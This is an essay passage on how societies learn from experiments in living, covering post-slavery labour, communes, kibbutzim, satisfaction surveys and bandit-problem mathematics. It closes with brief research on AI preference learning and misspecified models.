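The experiments discussed so far involve one person facing one decision, but the philosopher Ryan Muldoon bases a theory of politics on experiments by groups. Political philosophers who follow John Rawls usually justify a political order by showing that citizens could accept its principles for reasons they all share. Muldoon would justify it by citizens' ability to reject the consensus and try alternatives. He thinks that nobody can work out the best arrangement in advance, and that a theory of justice presented as finished mostly answers the problems of its own time. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, Muldoon says that we are on firmer ground "when fewer people share the same conception of the good".

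In *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* (2016), Muldoon describes how this might work. People first look for rules that many different outlooks support. They then bargain over rights and burdens, and anyone can refuse a deal that leaves them worse off by their own standards. Finally they live under the deal, try new arrangements on a small scale, and take what they learn into the next round. Scott, introducing a symposium on the book, gives the example of Lakota people who hold rituals at Devils Tower in Wyoming, where other people climb. The Lakota might give up some other public benefit if the climbers stayed away during the rituals. The climbers would not have to believe that the place is sacred, and after a few years both sides would know whether they could live with the arrangement.

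In Anderson's account, Mill tests a conception of the good by trying to live by it, and judges for himself whether it is compelling. Muldoon has groups test social arrangements, including rules of justice, and other groups judge these by adopting or ignoring them, for their own reasons. Some questions need a group, since nobody can find out alone whether raising children in common works. But an arrangement can spread because it is cheap to run or recruits well, even while many of its members feel as dejected as Mill did in the winter of 1826. Muldoon's society would still need Anderson's kind of evidence, which is people's own experience of living by a conception of the good, or it would learn only which arrangements last.

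People's decision to stay in an arrangement can mislead in the same way. Muldoon assumes that people who lose by a bargain will withdraw from it. Fumagalli (2019), in *Perspectives That Matter*, replies that vulnerable members of a group may face severe social consequences for leaving, and that the most marginalised may not get to bargain at all. If so, their staying is poor evidence that the arrangement is good for them. Frazer, in a review of *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, also objects that Mill kept risky experiments private, among people who knew the risks, whereas an experiment with basic rights exposes people who never agreed to it. Muldoon answers such worries by saying that everyone holds a veto when the bargain is made and can reopen it later, but reopening it does little for someone the failed version has already ruined.

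### Whose discovery is it?

Gerald Gaus, a political philosopher who shared many of Muldoon's aims, thought that like-minded people could learn from one another's experiments but that a diverse society as a whole rarely could. Muldoon borrows a picture from the study of science, in which researchers explore a landscape without a map. Each position is a research approach, and the height of the ground there is the importance of what the approach would reveal. Explorers who start in different places help one another, because when one of them reports a hill, the others agree that it is a hill. But in Scott's symposium, Gaus imagines that Alf reports a height of 100 at a spot where Betty finds 0. Their searches are then of little use to each other. Gaus thought politics was usually like this. Alf might see market socialism as the perfect solution, for example, while Betty sees it as a grave injustice.

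Muldoon replies that the height is really a summary of several separate results, and that people can share the results without agreeing on the summary. If an experiment has results z₁, z₂ and so on, and person i gives them the weights wᵢ₁, wᵢ₂ and so on, then its value to that person is

Vᵢ = wᵢ₁z₁ + wᵢ₂z₂ + …

Suppose a commune scores 8 for company and 3 for privacy, and a private household scores 4 and 8. Alf gives company a weight of 0.8 and privacy 0.2, so the commune is worth 7.0 to him and the household 4.8. Betty's weights are the reverse, so the commune is worth 4.0 to her and the household 7.2. Both learn much more from the same report than they would from a former member who told them only that the commune was wonderful. Muldoon accepts that Gaus would be right about groups that share no such results and cannot reinterpret each other's.

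This deals well with the fact that people value different things, and it implies that experimenters should publish details rather than verdicts. But it doesn't deal with the fact that people respond differently to the same life. Even if Alf found company in the commune, Betty might not, just as Roebuck found little in Wordsworth. To allow for that, a report has to describe the people as well as the results, and many kinds of people have to try the life. The parts of a life may also be inseparable. The companionship of a monastery, for example, may depend on a faith that an interested atheist can't adopt.

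The formula also takes the reader's weights as given, but living can change them, as it changed Mill's. If Mill had read a detailed report at nineteen on a life with plenty of poetry in it, he would have given the poetry almost no weight of its own, and the report would not have moved him. Other people's results can help someone find the life that best fits their existing values, but are much less likely to show them that those values are wrong.

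Knowing someone who leads a life is a middle course between reading about it and leading it. Muldoon believes that acceptance of gay people in the United States grew because more Americans found out that they knew a gay person, not because of any new argument. He gives no data. If he is right, acquaintance can change people's weights without changing how they live. Fred D'Agostino, another contributor to the symposium, doubts that this will work on people who despise each other, since they may refuse a benefit if it also helps the other side. Muldoon largely agrees and has no single remedy. He hopes that trade, food, music and the habits of the next generation will each win over a few more people, and he regards segregation as one of the main obstacles. A country could protect every unusual way of life and still learn very little from them if the people who lead them never meet anyone else.

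## What have real experiments in living shown?

When slavery ended in the Caribbean and the United States, people at the time called what followed an experiment. It tested slaveholders' long-standing prediction that black people would not work unless forced to. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) also treats it as an experiment. She argues that societies can improve their moral principles by trying them out, and that they are more likely to correct their biases when everyone affected helps to set up the trial and interpret the results. Her cases include Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where freed people did both on their own initiative.

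### Free labour after slavery

Planters, officials and freed people were testing different things. Planters wanted to know whether they could still grow sugar and cotton at a profit. Officials worried about exports, taxes and public order. Many white abolitionists understood freedom as the right to sell one's own labour, so they looked for steady wage work. Most freed people wanted to live without a master, preferably on their own land. When a family left a sugar estate to grow yams on a hillside, the planter, the official and some abolitionists saw a failure, but the family had got what it wanted.

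In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, the slaves rebelled in 1791 and had won legal freedom by 1794. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave and general who came to govern them, then ordered freed labourers to return to the plantations where they had lived before abolition. *Freedoms Won* summarises the order, under which those who stayed away faced arrest by the army. Louverture needed plantation exports to pay for an army that could keep France from restoring slavery. Later governments also tried to keep labourers on the plantations. Moral's *Boyer’s Rural Code* describes how President Boyer's administration revived an old doctrine that cultivators must work to feed the soldiers who protect the fields.

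The cultivators could flee to the mountains, and many did, some burning the cane fields behind them, according to Reason's *Seeing Like an Anarchist*. The government eventually stopped restricting where people could move and what contracts they could make, and slowly began to recognise some of their informal land claims. These changes ended the plantations. *The Evolution of Land and Labor in the Haitian Revolution, 1791-1820* (2015) traces how one of the most prosperous plantation economies in the Americas became a republic of peasant proprietors.

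This is strong evidence about what freed Haitians wanted, because they held out for it for decades against their own rulers. It is weaker evidence about how well peasant farming served them, because Haiti's later poverty was partly due to the huge indemnity France demanded in 1825 in return for recognising the country. It is also unclear which institution had failed. *Accidental socialism* treats the same events as an unplanned test of state ownership, since the French landlords had fled or died and the state tried to run their land. If the plantations failed because officials managed them badly, we can learn less about free labour from their failure.

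The British Parliament designed the experiment in Jamaica and left most of the control with the slave-owners. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* explains that from 1834, field workers became "apprentices" who owed their former owners forty and a half hours of unpaid work a week. Slave-owners across Britain's colonies also received £20 million between them, more than a third of the government's annual budget, and apprentices who heard about this money thought it had bought their freedom. Officials hoped that apprenticeship would teach the habits of wage labour, but people learn little about wages from working without pay under threat of punishment. The system ended in 1838, two years early. Even then, employers in the British Caribbean could draw on a legal tradition that made a worker's breach of contract a crime punishable by prison, as Cazzola describes.

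Jamaican sugar output fell by about half, which many planters took as proof that freed people would not work without force. Griffith Hughes (2003) argues that the planters were to blame, because they needed their workers' cooperation but drove them off the estates by coercion. The British government, having already lost its North American colonies, hesitated to overrule a local assembly. A comparison between islands supports her argument. Antigua skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone at once in 1834. Estates occupied nearly all the land there and in Barbados, and sugar output held up on both islands. If freed people had been unwilling to work without force, output should have collapsed there too. But the comparison is not strong evidence in favour of wage labour, because many Antiguans stayed on the estates because they had nowhere else to live.

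Mill joined the argument over what Jamaica had shown. In 1849 his old friend Carlyle complained that freed Jamaicans sat eating pumpkins while the sugar crop rotted. Mill replied that work has no value in itself, and he opposed Carlyle's gospel of work with "the gospel of leisure". People could see a fall in sugar exports as a loss or a gain, depending on what they thought the sugar workers' lives were for.

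The American trial began during the Civil War. In November 1861 the Union navy captured Port Royal, in the Sea Islands of South Carolina, and the white planters fled, leaving behind nearly 200 plantations and about 10,000 slaves. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Port Royal Experiment* records that some of the freed people began farming plots they had surveyed themselves. The Treasury sent an abolitionist, Edward Pierce, to assess the situation, and in February 1862 he reported that the former slaves were willing to work as free men and women. He also reported that nearly all the plantations were potentially strong investments, according to the National Park Service's *Labor Reforms of the Port Royal Experiment*.

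Northerners therefore wanted cotton. In the first year field hands harvested about 90,000 pounds of it, at a wage of one dollar for every 400 pounds, according to VCU Libraries' *Port Royal Experiment*. At that rate the whole harvest earned them about $225 between them. Such a wage can hardly explain why the freed people worked, so the result is poor evidence about how well wages motivate anyone. They asked for schooling and land, but much of the land went to white northerners instead, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Port Royal Experiment*.

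After the Civil War, President Andrew Johnson returned abandoned land to its former owners across the South, and most freed people had little choice but to work for planters. They still had some control over the terms, because they refused to work in gangs, went on strike and left the worst employers. One South Carolinian observed that they all seemed to want to rent land. *White Landlords, Black Sharecroppers* describes the resulting system, sharecropping, as a compromise. Each family farmed a separate plot of 20 to 50 acres and usually gave the landowner half the crop. Families no longer worked under an overseer, but PBS calls the arrangement fundamentally unequal and says it was organised to keep black farmers from ever getting ahead.

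Anderson concludes that in all these societies the freed people's participation produced more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have established. No one can observe the regime those arguments would have produced, but the surviving official plans mostly called for supervised plantation work, and freed people usually ended up with something less restrictive. So the conclusion seems right but modest, since sharecropping was freer than gang labour but still bad.

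How much anyone else learned is less clear. A planter who rents out land because nobody will work for him in a gang may do so without changing his mind. Anderson says only that the freed people's resistance partially corrected racist perceptions. Fuerstein, in *Democratic Experiments*, sets out the reasoning from Anderson's related work on British abolition. Defenders of slavery expected production to collapse after abolition because they thought black people were naturally lazy and wanted nothing beyond subsistence. Once free workers responded to pay, the supposed racial trait began to look like an effect of slavery.

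Emmer's *The Big Disappointment* gives a gloomier account of the Caribbean. On average, he writes, former slaves neither became independent farmers nor improved their income and status as plantation workers as many had hoped, and abolitionists were dismayed. Emmer's averages are good evidence against the abolitionists' promise of general prosperity. But the claim about laziness was supposed to hold everywhere, and Antigua and Barbados still contradict it.

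### How far the case can stretch

In her wider work, Anderson draws stronger lessons from American slavery. She argues that appeals to the Golden Rule and to equality before God settled nothing, because people disputed how these principles applied, and that the powerful listen to reason only when resistance stops them from getting their way. Critics object that she bases a law of history on one institution in one country, and point out that animals and young children have gained legal protection without organising any resistance.

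Haiti and Jamaica add less evidence than they seem to, because all three societies grew export crops with African slaves under similar racial doctrines, and the later ones watched the earlier ones closely. They are closer to one case with variations than to three independent tests. Fuerstein adds American school desegregation and same-sex marriage, where public support grew largely after courts and legislatures had acted. He thinks living under new rules changes people's relationships and, through them, their emotional responses to one another. That fits the order of events, but support for same-sex marriage might have grown anyway. The strong claim that argument without resistance achieves nothing goes well beyond this evidence. The criticism does not undermine the weaker claim that people who design a way of life for others tend to miss what those others want from it, and find out sooner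 if the others can refuse.

Another objection concerns whose experience counts. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, aims to identify progress without assuming that present-day morals are correct, by asking whether a change came about through learning. Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, reply that her method already assumes that all human beings have equal moral status. Anderson tells us to weigh the harms and benefits to everyone affected, but a convinced slaveholder would deny that harms to his slaves mattered equally. Blunden and Lane defend the assumption themselves, arguing that it helps large groups of strangers to cooperate.

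I think the objection succeeds against half of what emancipation seems to show. A slaveholder who predicts that free people won't work has made a factual mistake, and he can discover it without granting them equal status. But if he concedes that they are happier and says their happiness doesn't matter, no experiment will refute him.

### Communes that last

People joined nineteenth-century American communes voluntarily, and there were enough communes for researchers to compare them statistically. Founders usually set the rules, and members pooled their work and often their property. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected historical data on the rituals and restrictions that 83 of these communes imposed, to test the theory that religious demands requiring sacrifice promote cooperation. Any commune has to stop people from living off the work of others, and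 people who want to do that are unlikely to join if they must give up meat, sex and contact with the outside world.

Religious communes lasted longer than secular ones, which were up to four times as likely to dissolve in any given year. Religious communes that demanded more of their members survived longer, but stricter demands made no such difference among secular communes. A common interpretation is that sacrifices hold a group together only if its members believe the sacrifices are sacred.

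In *My Spiritual Journey Part 5*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson prefers a simpler explanation, that demanding commitments weed out uncommitted members whether or not the group is religious. But if that were so, strict secular communes should also have outlasted lax ones, and they didn't. Causation could also run the other way. A group that already gets on well can impose rules that would break up a quarrelsome one, and a commune that lasts fifty years has more time to adopt rules and leave records of them.

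Even if the religious explanation is right, it explains only why some communes survived, not whether their members lived well. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter counted a commune as successful if it lasted 25 years, and later scholars objected that this ignores why people joined and whether they got what they came for. The Shakers, who gave up sex and private property, have lasted more than two centuries and have only a handful of members left. A student commune that gives everyone three good years and then breaks up would fail Kanter's test. A commune can also last because it owns good land, recruits well or frightens its members.

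A quick collapse is no easier to interpret. In 1825 Robert Owen, the manager of New Lanark, founded a community at New Harmony, Indiana, which collapsed within about two years. Owen blamed the members, saying the old society had prepared them badly for the new one. Josiah Warren, who had lived there, blamed the demand that such different people agree, and later founded villages on the opposite principle. Both explanations fit the collapse, and each man chose the one that suited his later plans.

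### Equal pay and children's houses

Israel's kibbutzim provide a better record, because there have been more than 250 of them and government data cover both members who left and members who stayed. Jewish settlers founded the first one in 1910. Members owned property in common, governed themselves by vote and received roughly equal shares whatever work they did. Equal sharing lasted for most of the twentieth century, although economists would expect it to drive the most productive members to leave.

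The economist Ran Abramitzky (2008), in *The Limits of Equality*, found that the most productive members were indeed the likeliest to leave, but that a kibbutz's wealth held many of them back. Members who left gave up their claim on the common property. In simplified form, a member who cares only about living standards leaves when

w > s + k

where w is what she could earn outside, s is her equal share, and k is the value of what she would forfeit by going. In the 1980s many kibbutzim fell deeply into debt, which lowered both s and k. Engineers and managers now had more reason to leave, and the obvious way to keep them was to pay them more. From the late 1990s most kibbutzim moved away from equal pay, usually with a safety net for low earners. Those that had stayed rich or strongly ideological kept more of their equality.

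This is good evidence that equal pay is hard to maintain when skilled people can earn much more nearby, but it doesn't show that equal pay made life worse. The reforms helped an engineer more than a laundry worker, and the two might judge them differently. The earlier decades don't prove that members approved of equality either, since some may have stayed only because they couldn't afford to leave. Exit requires the means to leave as well as the right. A member of a rich kibbutz had the right, but she had to give up most of what she had helped to build.

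Kibbutzim also raised children communally. In most, children slept in a children's house, cared for by trained staff, and spent a few hours a day with their parents. The founders hoped to free women from housework and raise less possessive people. Many mothers came to want their children at home, and by the late 1990s the last kibbutzim had given up communal sleeping.

*Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi and colleagues, 1994) compared 23 infants who slept communally with 25 kibbutz infants who slept at home. About 80 per cent of the infants who slept at home were securely attached, compared with 48 per cent of those who slept communally. Secure attachment roughly means that a child seeks comfort from its mother after a short separation and then settles. Both groups spent their days in kibbutz care, so the difference points fairly specifically to the sleeping arrangements.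 However, the study was small, and families were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of kibbutz. It also measured one outcome, in infants who had not chosen to take part, and a person who grew up in a children's house might value friendships from it that no test of attachment would detect.

### The people who left

A visitor who wants to know what life in a commune is like will usually ask the people who live there. Suppose that 100 people join. Half of them thrive, at 8 on a ten-point scale of happiness, and half are miserable, at 3, so the average is 5.5. Over two years, five of the happy members and forty of the miserable ones leave. The visitor then surveys the 55 who remain and finds an average of

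(45 × 8 + 10 × 3) / 55 ≈ 7.1

A survey that includes only the members who stayed in a commune makes life there look much better than it was for all the people who tried it, even if nobody's life there has improved. Researchers call this survivorship bias. A list of communes has the same bias if those that failed in their first winter left no records.

If leaving were impossible, the visitor would meet all 100 members and find the true average of 5.5, provided they felt safe enough to answer honestly. But when members are free to leave, their departures are also evidence, because the visitor can count the 45 who left and ask them why. She should ask because a count alone would not distinguish a miserable kibbutz member from a talented engineer who left the kibbutz for a good job.

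Even the 5.5 figure applies only to people who wanted to join. It is the useful figure for someone thinking of joining, but it could badly mislead a government considering making everyone live this way.

### Asking people how satisfied they are

Researchers can avoid some of this by comparing ways of life that people were mostly born into. For *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with limited incomes*, Galbraith and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,966 people in Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites around the world. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, although estimated cash incomes at most sites were below $1,000 a year. Four sites averaged more than 8, about as high as the happiest rich countries, while the lowest averaged 5.1.

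Galbraith and colleagues have good evidence that people can be satisfied without a high income, even though national surveys generally find that people in richer countries are more satisfied. They have much less evidence about what makes the satisfied communities satisfied. The gap between 5.1 and 8 is large, and "small-scale society" covers herders, farmers and fishers who may have little in common except low cash incomes.

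The main index in the Global Flourishing Study has twelve questions, two for each of six areas: happiness and life satisfaction, health, meaning, character, relationships, and financial security. The study's first main results, which VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues published in 2025, cover more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories. Indonesia had the highest average and Japan the lowest. Several rich countries scored well on financial security and on people's overall rating of their lives but lower on meaning.

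A single scale hides such differences, and an index that adds up the answers with equal weights rests on a particular view of what makes a life good. The six separate scores are more useful to readers who, like Alf and Betty, weigh things differently.

Separate scores can still mislead. People in some countries avoid the ends of a scale out of modesty or habit, so part of the gap between Indonesia and Japan may come from how people answer. Many surveys ask people to place themselves on a ladder running from the worst possible life to the best, and Nilsson and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, found that the image of a ladder made people think more about status and money. A comparison between one community's satisfaction score and another country's ladder score may therefore reflect differences in the questions as well as in people's lives.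 Contented answers can also reflect adaptive preferences, meaning that people have come to want what is available to them.

Survivorship bias also affects satisfaction surveys. A survey of a remote village misses the young people who hated it and moved to the city, as well as the children who died. If a fifth of children die before they are five, the adults may still truthfully report an average satisfaction of 8, but that average leaves out the lives that ended early. Someone comparing the village with a suburb needs the death rate as well as the satisfaction score.

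Most people in these surveys also know only one of the lives being compared, so they aren't competent judges in Mill's sense. The Global Flourishing Study could partly address this because it surveys the same people every year. Some of them will move from a village to a city, or leave or join a religion, and researchers can compare their answers before and after. People who make such changes are still unusual, and the change may alter how they use the scale, but they report on each life while living it, so the comparison doesn't depend on their memory.

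## When does a decision maker stop trying alternatives too soon?

Trying a new way of life usually means giving up one that works tolerably well. Owen's followers left their old lives for New Harmony, which soon collapsed, and Mill expected most experiments to fail. A society therefore has to decide how many failures to accept for an occasional discovery.

Mathematicians study this choice as a *bandit problem*, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines whose payouts are unknown, and each pull gives a little information about that machine as well as a payout. Exploitation is playing the machine with the best record so far. Exploration is playing another machine partly to learn how good it is, even though it is expected to pay less now. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*, give the example of choosing between a favourite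 restaurant and one that has just opened. The general problem is much harder than it looks. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle's remark that it wore out many Allied analysts during the Second World War.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose that everyone in a society lives life A, which yields 0.6 per generation on a scale where 1.0 is a very good life. Nobody has tried life B. There is a 20 per cent chance that B yields 1.0, and otherwise it yields 0.3, so on average it yields

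0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

A society that always picks the life with the highest expected yield stays with A forever and never finds out about B.

Now suppose that everyone lives B for one generation, and that this settles how good B is. The trial costs 0.16 on average, the difference between 0.6 and 0.44. Afterwards people keep B if it went well and return to A if it didn't, so the average yield of each later generation is

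0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

That is 0.08 more than A yields. This gain is the *value of information*, which is how much evidence is expected to improve later choices. It is positive even though the trial will fail four times out of five, because people can leave a way of life that fails.

Whether 0.08 per generation repays a cost of 0.16 depends on how much later generations count. The discount factor, δ, is the weight that a decision maker gives to each generation relative to the one before. The later gains add up to

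0.08 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.08 × δ / (1 − δ)

which exceeds 0.16 when δ is above 2/3. A low δ need not mean indifference to the future. It may also reflect doubt about whether there will be later generations, or whether they will live in conditions where the result still applies.

If only 1 per cent of people take part, the loss from the trial falls to 0.0016, while everyone still gains 0.08 in each later generation. The trial is then worth running at any δ above about 0.02. At a δ of 0.9, it is worth running as long as B has at least about one chance in 1,200 of being the better life. A single decision maker may also be more willing to run the trial than competing ones, since Fishman and Rob (1997) found in a model of pricing that competition weakens firms' incentive to experiment.

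Mathematicians have worked out roughly how big a trial of simple medical treatments should be. Suppose that T people need one of two treatments, each of which either works or fails. Doctors split the first N people equally between the treatments, then give everyone else whichever did better. Jacko reports that if any success rate was equally likely at the start, the best N approaches √(2T) as T grows. For eight billion people, that is about 126,000. Ways of life are much harder to judge than medical treatments, but the formula suggests that a society could learn a great deal while nearly everyone carried on as before.

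All this assumes that the result is clear, that it transfers to everyone, and that people can undo the trial. If nobody remembered how to live A after a generation of B, trying B would mean 0.44 forever instead of 0.6, and no amount of patience would make that worthwhile. A small trial avoids this danger because the other 99 per cent still live A. But some arrangements, such as a new criminal law, are hard to try on 1 per cent of a population.

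People can also lose the chance to try B if the few who practise it give it up, because their unwritten skills may disappear. At δ = 0.9, the option of running the small trial is worth about 0.72, more than a generation of life A.

### The Gittins index

When several lives are untried, the order of the trials matters, and the number of possible plans quickly becomes unmanageable. In 1974 the statisticians John Gittins and David Jones found a way to rate each option separately. *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) calls their theorem perhaps the most powerful result about bandit problems. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

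For life B, the comparison asks how good a guaranteed life would have to be before trying B stopped being worthwhile. Call its yield λ. Keeping the guaranteed life forever is worth λ / (1 − δ). Trying B yields 0.44 now, on average, and after that either 1.0 or a return to λ. The two choices are equally good when

λ / (1 − δ) = 0.44 + (0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × λ) × δ / (1 − δ)

which gives

λ = (0.44 − 0.24δ) / (1 − 0.8δ)

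This λ is B's Gittins index. It is 0.44 for someone who cares only about the present, 0.6 when δ is 2/3, and 0.8 when δ is 0.9. A decision maker with a δ of 0.9 should therefore prefer trying B to a guaranteed life of 0.79, even though B's average yield is far lower. Always choosing the option with the highest index is the best plan when the options are independent, the future is endless, and each generation's weight is the same fraction of the previous one's.

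The index also corrects a bias against long shots. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with boxes that either hold a prize or are empty. One box is already open and holds a prize worth 10. The second has a one-in-two chance of holding 14, and the third has a one-in-five chance of holding 18. Opening a box costs 1, and the player can keep only one prize. A player who can open just one more box should choose the second, which gives an average result of 11 rather than 10.6. But a player who can open both should start with the third, which gives an average of 11.4 rather than 11.3. If the third box is empty, the player can still open the second, whereas a player who starts with the second and finds 14 stops without trying for the 18.

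The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin point out that it can be arbitrarily large in other cases. A planner who looks only one step ahead will keep putting off ways of life that would probably fail but would be far better than the rest if they succeeded.

### How an optimal learner gets stuck

So far, one generation of B has been enough to show which life is better. With less reliable evidence, a decision maker can follow the best possible policy and still end up in the worse life forever. The economist Michael Rothschild proved a result of this kind in 1974, for a seller who chooses among a fixed set of prices without knowing how customers will respond. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild showed that a seller who follows an optimal policy is not, in general, certain to learn the truth eventually.

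Lives A and B show why. Suppose that everyone must live B to test it, that each generation's verdict is right only four times in five, and that people have nothing else to go on. By Bayes' rule, one bad verdict lowers the chance that B is the better life from 0.2 to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.06

B's expected yield is now only 0.34, and B would need two good verdicts in a row to look better than A. At a δ of 0.9, the best policy is to abandon B as soon as bad verdicts outnumber good ones. Even if B is the better life, a decision maker following this policy will abandon it one time in four. At a δ of 0.99, the best policy is to wait until bad verdicts outnumber good ones by two, and the risk falls to one in sixteen.

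The mistake is permanent because people living A produce no evidence about B. Everyone has reasoned correctly, and going back to B would look like a bad choice to anyone with the same evidence.

Easley and Kiefer (1988) showed that under general conditions a learner's beliefs settle, but not always on the truth, and that complete learning is the best policy only in some cases. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, found that what a learner discovers depends largely on whether the payoff changes smoothly from one option to the next. If it does, small departures from current practice can show which direction is better. A society could more easily miss a good way of life that is very different from its own if the ways of life in between are worse.

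Impatience is a large part of why decision makers stop too soon. Jacko contrasts policies that balance learning against present rewards with a tradition, going back to the mathematician Herbert Robbins, that puts finding the better option first. To be sure of finding it, a decision maker has to keep trying every option forever, though it can do so less and less often. For A and B, that could mean always keeping a few people in B, however bad its record.

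Collecting more data about one option doesn't replace trying the others. Harrison and colleagues describe a seller with two theories of demand, both of which predict that half of all customers will buy at a price of 1. As long as the seller charges 1, no number of sales can show which theory is right. Harrison and colleagues propose modified pricing rules that keep the total expected loss below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive. Similarly, if everyone follows way of life A, a system could record every detail of eight billion lives and still learn almost nothing about way of life B.

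A decision maker can also explore too much. A greedy rule, which tries each option once and then always picks the one with the best record, sometimes misses the best option forever. In a simple example in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), this happens at least one time in a hundred. But when many options are nearly as good as the best, the greedy rule quickly finds one of them while a rule that explores more is still sampling poor ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) calls this "free exploration". So if many ways of life are nearly as good as the best, a society that tries only some of them loses little.

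I doubt this reassures people living A, though. Free exploration depends on starting with a good number of options and dropping the ones that disappoint. People who start in A and expect B to be worse have nothing prompting them to try B, so people with comfortable but mediocre lives may find it hardest to learn whether another life would be better.

### Variety for a while, or for good

If people are all alike and B's worth never changes, a society needs variety only until it knows what B is worth. Jacko describes an analysis of the best policy for a decision maker who discounts the future. Under this policy, the decision maker starts by gathering information, gradually does less of it, and ends up choosing the same option every time. Mill would not have objected, since he accepted that diversity might one day stop being useful.

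Suppose instead that people differ, and that B yields 1.0 for one person in five and 0.3 for everyone else. B still averages 0.44, and a society that puts each person in the life that suits them averages 0.68, the same figure as before. But when everyone was alike, 0.68 was an average over two possible futures, and in each of them everyone ended up living the same way. Now the society can have 0.68 in every generation, provided that it keeps both A and B.

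A trial can do harm if the decision maker wrongly assumes that everyone is alike. If a random 1 per cent of people tried B, they would report an average of 0.44, and a planner who compares averages would reject B for everyone, including the fifth of the population who would thrive in it. If only the people B suits volunteer, they will report 1.0. The planner may then move everyone to B, and the average will fall from 0.6 to 0.44.

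Sorting people also involves a loss that recurs with each new generation. If nobody can tell in advance whom B suits, everyone has to try it for part of their life. Suppose an adult life has ten periods and a person tries B in the first. They give up 0.16 on average in that period and gain 0.08 in each of the other nine, so the lifetime average is 0.656, still better than 0.6. Someone with fewer than three periods left would lose on average by trying B. A reliable test of temperament would remove the need for this trial, but the society would still need to keep both ways of life available.

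Even when people are alike, answers can go out of date. Farming with a tractor is a different life from farming with a plough, so even if B was fairly rejected two centuries ago, it may be worth checking again. If B is bad, keeping 1 per cent of people in it lowers the average by only 0.003 per generation, though a decision maker should remember that each of those people loses 0.3.

In practice nobody starts out knowing how alike people are, and a single estimate of 0.44 for B doesn't show it. *Vision* (2026), which discusses AI assistants for the home, distinguishes an assistant that doesn't know what one person prefers from an assistant that knows its users want incompatible things. More evidence helps with ignorance but doesn't resolve disagreement, so an assistant that mistakes disagreement for ignorance may keep searching for one right answer that doesn't exist.

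### When the scoring is wrong

An optimizer that gives B no chance of being good has no reason to try it. Information about B has no value to it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability, so a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Harrison and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the seller gives both theories some chance. Designers can build in a zero by accident if they leave a way of life off the list of options. To avoid this, they would have to give some probability to every way of life, including those nobody has thought of yet, which is not easy.

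A faulty measure is harder to deal with. Suppose that B really is the better life and yields 1.0, but 0.7 of this comes from something missing from the optimizer's model of flourishing, perhaps the fellowship of people who share a faith. The optimizer runs the trial properly and records 0.3, exactly the score it expected if B were worse, so it returns everyone to A and stops investigating. Before the trial it gave B a 20 per cent chance of being better, and now it gives B none. The experiment has left it worse informed, and repeating it with a million more people would produce the same score.

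This is a *misspecified model*. None of its settings matches the truth, so more data cannot fully correct it. The optimizer can adjust its estimate of how B scores, but none of its model's settings makes fellowship count.

A decision maker with a correct measure can find out which life scores best by trying different lives. Trying them will not reveal a mistake in the measure if the decision maker has no other way to judge the results. Most of the mathematics of bandit problems concerns which option scores best, because it assumes that the decision maker can measure payoffs correctly.

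The same arithmetic applies when an optimizer is uncertain about its scoring. Suppose its model includes fellowship, and it gives a 10 per cent chance that fellowship counts. B is worth 1.0 if fellowship counts and 0.3 if it doesn't, or 0.37 on average, so the optimizer keeps A. Finding out whether fellowship counts would be worth 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per generation. Measuring how much fellowship B has would be worth nothing, because the optimizer already knows that. It needs evidence about whether fellowship matters, such as whether people who have lived both lives would go back to B, and why. It also has to let their answers change the scoring.

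*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) reports a user study of a small version of this problem in robotics. A robot had to move a mug while keeping it upright, staying close to the table, and keeping away from a laptop and a person. The robot's goal initially underspecified either the laptop or the person, and participants answered ten questions comparing possible movements. Questions like these can help when the designers know roughly what might be missing, but it is much harder to ask a useful question about a good that nobody has put into the model.

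*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a machine that receives a record of a person's choices and can either recommend something or defer to the person. If the machine is certain of its scoring, it cannot learn anything from the record about what matters. But an uncertain machine still needs a rule for turning choices and testimony into evidence of value, and that rule can be wrong too. If the rule treats every contented answer as proof of a good life, it will misjudge people whose preferences have adapted to bad conditions. No design removes this risk completely, so it helps if people can object in ways the designers did not plan for.

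### A machine that helps people find out

AI researchers have often assumed that people know what they want, apart from occasional mistakes, and that a machine can infer their preferences from their choices. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) instead models a person who is still learning their own preferences. The person asks for an option, and a machine decides whether to give them that option or a different one. The person learns from experiencing the result. The machine sees what the person asks for but not how much they enjoy what they get.

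A decision maker can stop trying alternatives too soon in a case much like A and B, where the worth of one option is known and the worth of the other is not. The person always asks for whichever option looks best so far, and the machine supplies whichever one the person has asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can get stuck, because once both settle on the familiar option in the same round, they stay with it forever, even if the other is better. The machine treats the person's habit as a considered preference and reinforces it.

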